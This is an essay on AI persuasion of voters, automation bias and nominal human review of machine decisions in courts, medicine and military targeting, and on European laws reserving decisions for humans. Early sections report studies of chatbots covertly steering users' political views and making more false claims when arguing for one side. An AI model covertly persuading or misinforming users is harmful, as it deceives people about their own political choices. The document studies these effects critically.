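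The researchers had told the models to be truthful, but the models still made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) stress this difference in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary in *Nature*. If voters on both sides used such chatbots equally, those hearing the case for the right would hear more falsehoods.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

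All these participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers had arranged for them to discuss politics. Most people use chatbots for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a holiday. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a company could influence the opinions of such users. From August to late September 2026, 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used a chatbot built for the study. For some of them, it argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

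Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as a referendum on paying everybody $1,500 a month. They estimated that the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, though the 1-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

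The hidden campaign had few chances to reach its targets. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw any. Targets whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income were no more persuaded. The targets also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

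This is the best evidence so far from everyday use, though it concerns a policy, not a candidate. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to work even less well in a prominent election, where people's opinions are firmer. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. They suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions, which could reveal a sudden political tilt.

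### Voters who ask for advice

The result is less reassuring about people who raise the subject themselves, because they supply the opening that the hidden campaign lacked. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reported that some Americans were seeking such help before the November elections. They seem to be few. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September, though that would still be 10,000 requests in every 100 million conversations.

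The advice is mixed in quality. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots get facts about voting wrong and recommend candidates. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the recommendations more systematically. They told Google's Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election thought about taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them, then asked it to name a party.

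For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. In just over 10% of cases, its advice risked a worse match. People with little interest in politics or little formal education benefited most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard formula based on experts' ratings of the parties did, for reasons that are hard to identify. It hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

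Three issues are a weak basis for choosing a government. A voter may reasonably prefer a party whose climate policy is further from her own views because she thinks its leaders are honest. The study shows that a chatbot can match people to policies fairly well, and that a bias in the matching can be hard for a single user to notice.

A law that only humans may vote would not affect a man who photographs his ballot paper, asks a chatbot to choose, and copies its answers. He is a qualified voter and marks the paper himself. The secret ballot exists partly so that nobody can demand an explanation from him. (When such advice amounts to improper influence is a wider question, and it arises for judges and doctors too.)

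A legislature could instead forbid chatbots to recommend candidates. OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to do so before the 2024 American election, but that was the company's own choice, not a legal requirement. Newspapers, trade unions and churches tell people how to vote, and a free country lets voters listen to them. It would be hard to justify letting a voter ask a relative for advice but not a program. In the United States, such a ban would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech.

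The ban would also favor the voters who need help least. Germany already has the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches voters to parties by a published method, but the people who use such tools most are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. They would still have the questionnaire, newspapers and well-informed friends. A cleaner who works two jobs and has never read a manifesto might have nobody to ask.

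## When machine advice becomes the decision

A judge who signs whatever a program recommends has in effect let the program decide the case, whereas a voter who copies a chatbot's choices has still voted. A doctor who approves patients for assisted dying or an officer who approves air strikes could hand over the decision in the same way as the judge.

*Nominal review* is approval by a human who does not or cannot examine the case. It lets a government leave a decision to machines while obeying the letter of a law that reserves it for humans. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is the cost of paying people for the time it takes to check.

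### A thousand recommendations

In Sydney, Vos put a number on his worry about hurried reviewers: a judge who receives 1,000 decisions from a machine will inevitably end up approving them. In his Blackstone Lecture, Vos credited a similar point to Marc Clément, an administrative judge in Lyon. French and European rules restrict purely automated decisions, but a government can get round them if a machine does the calculations and "advises" an official, who then signs a long schedule of decisions. (The EU's top court narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.)

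In a hypothetical example, a judge who spends 20 minutes on each of 1,000 reviews needs 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. If the court gives her one week, she has less than two and a half minutes per case.

Even the full eight weeks may not reduce the number of errors. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the judge catches 30% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its right answers. She corrects 15 errors but introduces 19 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 54.

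To find the break-even point, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

When the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19. The judge must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, and this judge is only 15 times as likely. If the machine improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows what the same judge would do to three different machines:

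| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

A human reviewer improves the decisions of a poor machine but worsens those of a very good one, because a very good machine makes few errors for her to catch and gives many right answers that she could wrongly change.

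The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 15 errors she corrected had sent people to jail wrongly, and the 19 she introduced had only let people out, many would think the review worthwhile. The formula also assumes that she reviews every case. Suppose the program flags the 100 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewing only those takes 33 hours, corrects 12 errors and introduces about one, so 39 remain. This works only if the program's errors are concentrated in its low-confidence cases. But a law that requires a human in every case, as Engin and colleagues want for bail, would forbid such selective review, and the judge would spend most of her eight weeks on cases that didn't need her.

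### How people review in practice

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies help governments justify using flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. More evidence is now available, and it is less discouraging for judges than for doctors.

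In the Dane County bail trial that Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran, the judge did not simply defer to the risk score. In interim results covering about 40% of the cases enrolled, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that her decisions matched the score's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she had not seen it and 75.5% when she had. Most of the agreement would have happened without the score, so the 75.5% rate alone does not show that she was rubber-stamping its recommendations.

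Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the court studies they reviewed. In one, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. However, judges who overrule a score don't always improve on it. In the same study, judges' departures from the score tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, of 62 bail judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed aggravating circumstances in the file. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which are a weak predictor of misbehavior.

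The evidence on doctors who use language models is more worrying. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without access to AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because doctors lost good advice, not because bad advice misled them.

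Experience only partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

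Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76% and doctors without one scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but the doctors with AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

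*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real parallel to the invented judge. In the study, 46 doctors answered 736 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw a program's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The program clearly helped the doctors, but the published counts imply that it was right 87.5% of the time on its own. The doctors, who made the final decision, corrected 31 of the program's 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. They therefore finished with 128 errors, 36 more than the program alone. Exam questions suit machines, though, and a doctor with a real patient can see things that a written question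 leaves out.

A trial with real patients was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments and found no systematic difference between their notes and those of doctors without one. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

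The bail results offer only limited reassurance to courts that want AI to draft judgments. A bail score is a number based on a few facts the judge can look up herself, but a language model writes a fluent argument, which she may find harder to resist.

Some remedies are simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. A court could therefore make rejecting an AI draft as easy as accepting it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings with 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. They report that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true gain could be as small as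 1.4. Three other language models determined the colour of the light, so the doctors' improvement as reviewers came largely from machine guidance on where to look.

### Lavender, Maven and the school in Minab

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

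The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony that the army disputes. The system's logs might show whether the figure is accurate, but the army has not published them.

If the officers' account is right, their review could catch very few errors, since a civilian man whom the system had wrongly listed would pass the check. Lack of time would also be a poor excuse for spending only 20 seconds on each name. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or a month of full-time work for 77 analysts. An army could assign that many people, so the shorter review would have been a choice.

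Less is known about the human review behind the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. At least 123 children died, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes further than those officials did. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

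Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. The military delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

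David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but if the satellite images were too old to show a school, an officer could have studied them for an hour and still approved the strike. The officer would have needed a newer image, or a colleague whose job was to look for schools.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the American command in the region has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence. Although officials blamed the strike partly on AI, this could work if the second system draws on different sources from the first.

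Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such problems will get worse as armies adopt AI agents, built on language models, that combine reports from drones, radar and intercepted messages. Suppose a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent breaks the task into steps, decides which sensors to use and which conflicting reports to rely on, and may draw on stored information from earlier missions. It also decides when the evidence is strong enough to report back. The commander then reasons about evidence the agent selected.

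Davidovic compares her to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. The police's omission, not the prosecutor's signature, explains the mistake. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must help explain why a particular target was struck. She thinks that when agents choose the evidence, a human's final approval fails this standard and is "little more than window-dressing". She also doubts that people could supervise the agents in real time without more AI.

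Human analysts have also chosen which evidence commanders see, but they at least exercised judgment, and an investigator could ask them why they discarded a report. The argument is weaker where the commander can demand the raw footage and has time to watch it. It is also partly a forecast, since Davidovic admits it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. She thinks banning the agents would be unrealistic, and would rather armies tested them much harder and stopped treating human approval as their main protection against mistakes.

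### When is a person who takes advice still deciding?

Everyone who decides carefully takes advice, so being influenced by a machine cannot be wrong in itself. It is harder to say when a person influenced by a machine is still making the decision, because each of the obvious tests has a counterexample.

**Disclosure** requires the human to know that the advice comes from a machine and how reliable it is. This doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions that they knew came from a machine, and the Lavender officers reportedly even knew the error rate. Open persuasion by a chatbot also worked far better on voters than hidden persuasion. Disclosure is still worth having, because a judge can't question advice she doesn't know she received.

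A stricter test is whether the machine gives **reasons that the human can check**. Chanda and colleagues' program cited its sources, and the doctors judged whether those sources supported its answer. When a doctor started with the right answer and the program gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the program, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. But reasons can evidently mislead people who check them, and a busy judge would probably check less carefully than a doctor in a study. Such reasons also aren't always necessary. A doctor may properly rely on a blood test whose chemistry she has forgotten, because it has a long record of being right.

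**Time and the power to refuse** may not be enough to protect people from bad machine advice. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and no obligation to use the AI, but the planted errors still misled them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure seemed to make their estimates worse, but it did not make them give up right answers more often. People also accept some machines that give them neither safeguard. A passer-by using an automatic defibrillator has little time and cannot make it deliver a shock that it advises against.

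Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum suggest a different test in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A company that secretly tuned its program to flatter judges, for example by citing their own past rulings, would be manipulating them. This is a good reason to forbid such tuning, but review can become nominal without manipulation. A judge who is tired on a Friday afternoon can end up accepting every recommendation from a program that has no such tuning. Influence that works through a known bias can also be harmless if it is open. Qazi and colleagues used an anchoring cue and a coloured light to direct doctors' attention, and the doctors reasoned better.

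An **observed rate of disagreement** is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether people are checking the machine's advice. A judge who has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row may not be reading them, or the recommendations may all have been sound. If a program calculates how many days prisoners have already served and never makes a mistake, a clerk who carefully repeats every calculation will always agree with it, and so will a colleague who signs without looking. A quota of disagreements wouldn't help, because the colleague could meet it by rejecting one answer in twenty at random.

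The two clerks would act differently if the program were wrong, and a court can test for that difference by planting errors. Airports already test screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A court could add closed cases to a judge's queue, some with a miscounted sentence, an invented precedent or a missing alibi. It could then estimate how often she catches errors and how often she overturns right answers, the two numbers in the break-even formula. These estimates would be rough. If she caught 15 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

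This test has a counterexample too. A judge might catch every planted error and still approve a three-year sentence without reading the offender's letter asking for mercy. If two, three and four years were all lawful, there was no error to catch, and the program's answer determined the sentence. It works better to have the judge choose a sentence before she sees the program's answer, as suggested earlier. She may still change her mind, as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did, but if she has recorded her first choice, an appeal court can ask why.

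### Clerks, experts and search warrants

Judges relied on other people's work long before AI. Most justices of the US Supreme Court share a pool of clerks who summarise thousands of petitions a year and recommend which to hear. Judges who can't follow the statistics of DNA evidence depend on an expert. If signing a clerk's draft counts as a judge's decision, it is fair to ask why signing a machine's draft should not.

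Human recommendations also get nominal review. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied more than 33,000 decisions on police requests for search warrants in Utah. Judges approved 98% of the requests. The median review took three minutes, and about one warrant in ten got a minute or less. The high approval rate may only show that the police apply when they have good grounds, but a minute seems too short to weigh the grounds for searching a home.

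So human advisers can pose the same problem. But a judge can ask her clerk what he left out of a memo, and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine an expert. A program will also answer such questions, but, as Bell warned, its answers may not reflect how it actually reached its advice.

The biggest difference between a clerk's drafts and a program's is volume. A clerk may need several days to draft a judgment, so a judge with two clerks can keep up with them, but a program can draft 1,000 judgments overnight. A judge who spent 20 minutes on each draft could review 24 in an eight-hour day and would need 42 working days to review all 1,000. A legislature could limit how many machine drafts a judge may approve in a day. The limit would be crude, and a judge could still approve drafts without reading them. But it would be easier to enforce than a duty to think, and it would force the government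 to pay for enough judges to keep its promise of a human decision. A government unwilling to pay for them should admit that machines are making the decisions and let people appeal to somebody who has time to read the file.

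## How laws reserve decisions for humans

France put one of the first rules against machine-made decisions into its data protection law of January 1978. A court could not base a judgment about someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of that person, while a ministry or a company could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Vos sees the French law as the origin of article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The EU adopted the looser wording, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and much of the argument since then has been about that word.

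### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The usual example is a website that refuses a loan without anybody reading the application. A machine may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

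The exception for authorised decisions makes article 22 a weak restraint on governments, since a parliament that wants to automate a decision can pass a law. The word "solely" would weaken it further if any human signature were enough to exempt a decision from the article. European data protection authorities say it isn't, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the practices the court counted as automated decisions, such as assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber had said that its staff checked the deactivations, but the court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

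In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended the rule to automated scores that someone else uses to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weight of each factor secret and said that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision.

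One of the court's reasons was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The ruling is the best legal answer so far to human review that exists in name only. By the same reasoning, if an official almost always did what a program recommended, the recommendation would count as the decision, even if the official signed it.

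But the CJEU did not define "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. That description would also fit a bank that checked every applicant and found that those with low scores were bad risks. To tell whether a bank did such checks or just followed the score, a court would have to look at applicants who had a low score but good evidence in their favour, such as a new, well-paid job.

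In a second case on credit scores, C-203/22, the CJEU held in February 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company arrived at their score. A company that claims trade secrecy must disclose the secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Regulators have also begun to enforce the SCHUFA ruling. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simpler scoring model and a free account where people can see their scores. These changes make scores easier to understand and contest. But a lender can also comply by obtaining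 applicants' consent, and then a human has to review an application only if the applicant asks.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule by moving away from the general ban, to the dismay of AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. A draft compromise among the member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

Britain has narrowed article 22, the ban on solely automated decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) reports that a government taskforce had proposed removing the article from UK law altogether. The outgoing Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, defended the right to human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a compromise that keeps the ban mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other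 serious decisions, people have a right to know that a machine decided, to respond, and to have a human step in. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which is clearer than the EU's wording. The rules therefore still apply when a British official signs without reading, but in most cases they now help people only after the machine has decided.

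### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they run, as the Spanish administrative lawyer Ponce Solé (2024) explains in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or similar control. How much oversight they provide depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for the police and border guards.

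Article 14 requires a human to oversee the system, but apart from that special case, it doesn't require a human to decide anything about an individual. An agency might well comply by having one trained employee watch a screen while a program rejected 10,000 applications, ready to stop it if it went wrong. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, writes that the Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful. Ponce Solé reads it as allowing public authorities to use them even in high-risk areas, and the text supports him. A ban has to come from article 22 or from national law.

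Ponce Solé also suggests a minimum for how much care an authority should take. He adapts a test for negligence from the American judge Learned Hand:

*c* = *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the probability of harm, *D* is how bad the harm would be, and *c* is the least the authority should spend on preventing it. If a program wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, and a wrongful refusal costs a family €10,000, the authority should spend at least €200 on each application. This is a useful reply to a ministry that budgets for two minutes of a clerk's time, but it holds only if the spending prevents the harm. A €200 review that catches 30% of wrongful refusals prevents only €60 of harm per application, and the money might do more good if spent on a better program.

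Ordinary administrative law can also restrain automated decisions. De Bellis compared how eleven legal systems would treat a tax demand and a fraud penalty issued to a taxpayer whose income and tax were the same as the year before. The authority's only explanation was that an algorithm had flagged the taxpayer. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the penalty would be invalid because the authority gave no reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the problem would be a lack of evidence. A clerk who sent the same letter without using an algorithm would presumably lose for the same reasons, so a taxpayer can often win without any rule that reserves the decision for a human.

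### The reserve of humanity

The *reserve of humanity* limits what a public authority may hand over to a machine, even if the authority supervises the machine well. Ponce Solé heard the phrase from a colleague, Silvia Díez, and brought it into the Spanish debate about AI in 2019. He applies it to *discretionary* decisions, where the law lets an official choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, an official might decide whether to let a struggling shopkeeper pay a tax debt in instalments.

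His argument starts from the right to good administration, which obliges officials to consider everything relevant to a case. He thinks neither of the main kinds of AI can do this. A program with fixed rules settles the outcome before anyone has seen the case, which English lawyers call fettering a discretion. In a similar case in 2015, Spain's Supreme Court struck down part of a decree on the prices of certain medicines. A statute had given the government discretion over those prices, but that part of the decree replaced it with an automatic calculation based on a single parameter.

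Ponce Solé also argues that systems that learn from data have no empathy, so they can't understand what poverty or illness does to a person. Nor, he says, can they make *abductive inferences*, which are guesses at the best explanation of the facts. For example, if a woman on benefits misses three appointments, all on Tuesdays, a good official may guess that she has dialysis on Tuesdays, although no form mentions it. Ponce Solé would therefore forbid fully automating discretionary decisions unless a statute expressly justified an exception, but he would let machines help officials make them.

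German law already has a similar rule, under which an authority may issue a fully automatic decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Catalonia permits automation only where objective criteria can be programmed in advance. Ponce Solé reports that other Spanish scholars disagree with him. Gamero, for example, argues that discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and that an algorithm may sometimes be the best way to do so.

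Judges developed the doctrine in Italy, as Ragone recounts. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts under a 2015 recruitment plan. The teachers didn't know the algorithm's rules and had no responsible official to ask. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that an algorithm is a rule made by people. The ministry therefore had to disclose who wrote it, how it worked and what data it used, and courts could review the algorithm. Three more judgments that year extended these protections to discretionary decisions and added that no decision may rest on an algorithm alone. In 2020 and 2021 the court built on this by requiring that a human be able to check, confirm or reject the result.

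Ragone admits that the doctrine looks neater in hindsight than it was. It is also looser than Ponce Solé's version, because it allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions as long as a human played a real part. In June 2025 the Council of State held that the public procurement code's rules on transparency and human involvement apply to an algorithm that decides, but not to one that merely supports an official. An agency can call almost any program a support tool, so the ruling leaves a loophole similar to the one the CJEU had closed for credit scores.

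Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gave AI only a supporting role throughout public administration and left a person responsible for every decision. Because every AI system in a ministry is now officially a support tool, courts have to look at how officials actually use it. Ragone proposes a test under which a decision is human only if the official understood the system's limits, judged its output critically against the facts of the case, was really able to depart from it, and takes legal responsibility. A judge can check from documents whether the official had the power to depart from the output and was responsible for the decision. It is much harder to prove that the official understood the system's limits and judged its output critically, since a lawyer could draft a standard paragraph claiming both for officials to paste into every file.

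### Would its reasons survive better machines?

Ponce Solé finished his article in March 2024 and limited it to the technology of the time. Progress since then has weakened his argument about abductive inference the most. Medical diagnosis is abductive, because it means guessing the best explanation of the symptoms, and language models have already outscored doctors at diagnosing written cases. A current model could probably guess why the woman misses her Tuesday appointments. A model that reads the whole file also doesn't have to follow rules fixed in advance, so using it need not fetter anyone's discretion.

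Ponce Solé does not rule out that machines could one day have empathy. He cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has suggested that machines built to protect themselves from damage might eventually develop something like feelings. But, as with judging, a program might get the facts about the woman's illness right without feeling anything.

Ponce Solé makes a comparison in passing that gives a firmer basis for reserving decisions for humans, one that doesn't depend on machines being less capable than people. Spanish law lets only career civil servants exercise certain public powers, because their secure position helps them resist pressure from politicians and lobbyists. A program lacks this protection, since a minister who dislikes its decisions can have it changed, but he would have to persuade or remove an official. Ponce Solé also cites McCann's worry that officials will hide behind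 a machine's decisions instead of taking responsibility for them, which could happen however capable the machine is.

They also change what the reserve should cover. Discretion alone would no longer be enough to reserve a decision for a human, because some discretionary decisions, such as whether a shopkeeper pays in six instalments or twelve, attract little lobbying. The reserve would matter most where somebody powerful wants a particular outcome or where an official must answer for serious harm, which brings it close to Engin and Hand's non-delegable core. Ponce Solé also relies on the precautionary principle, which supports a ban while the risks are poorly understood. A statute based on that principle should have an expiry date, so that legislators have to review the evidence.

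### Choices for a drafter

A legislature can reserve a list of functions for humans, such as sentencing and assessments for euthanasia, or it can set a general criterion, such as discretion or empathy. A list is easy to look up, but it will miss decisions that nobody had thought of when parliament passed it. A criterion covers new decisions, but people will keep going to court over what it means. Vos has suggested a more modest right to make governments and businesses choose openly which decisions they give to machines, which would at least give legislators a starting point.

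The legislature must also choose between a ban, a right to refuse a machine and a right of appeal. A ban protects people who don't know that a machine is involved, while a right to refuse protects them only if somebody has to tell them. The AI Act includes a duty to tell people about high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports a deal in May that would fix the date when this duty starts to apply.

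Appeals require the least human work, because humans review only the decisions that people contest. But if a program gets 5,000 decisions wrong and one victim in ten appeals, at least 4,500 errors remain. The appeal must also go to a human. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but Ragone notes that the version in force dropped the words requiring a natural person to do the review. On one reading, a second program could do it.

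The hardest choice is what the human must do. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what she is there for. They distinguish nine jobs, and each needs different conditions:

| Job | What the human would need |
|---|---|
| Correct the machine's mistakes | Time, evidence, and the power to change the result |
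| Take over in an emergency | A way to stop the machine and the skill to work without it |
| Justify the decision | Reasons that she understands and accepts |
| Protect the dignity of the person affected | Usually, contact with that person |
| Take responsibility | Enough control to make blame fair |
| Stand in for human values, or show that somebody has acted | Sometimes little more than being there |
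| Slow the process down | A minimum time for each case |
| Keep a human in work | A salary |
| Help people to use the system | Training in how to explain it |

A law that only requires human involvement lets the government choose the least demanding of these jobs. The jobs can also conflict. A reviewer whose job is to slow the process down will delay urgent corrections, and one whose job is to take the blame may approve whatever is easiest to defend.

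### Three rules and three cases

In the Blackstone Lecture, Vos suggested a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. He offered this as a possible start for a debate, and admitted that people would immediately disagree about which decisions those are. He saw no practical purpose in a rule requiring consent, although he relied on fully informed consent in his later Edinburgh lecture (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

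His proposal can be compared with two others, one based on SCHUFA and the other on having the human decide before the machine advises:

1. Everyone has a right to material human consideration of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence.
2. No machine may make a decision that seriously affects a person, and a machine has made the decision if the human drew strongly on its output.
3. For each decision on a list, a named human must study the evidence for at least 30 minutes and record a decision with reasons before seeing a machine's recommendation.

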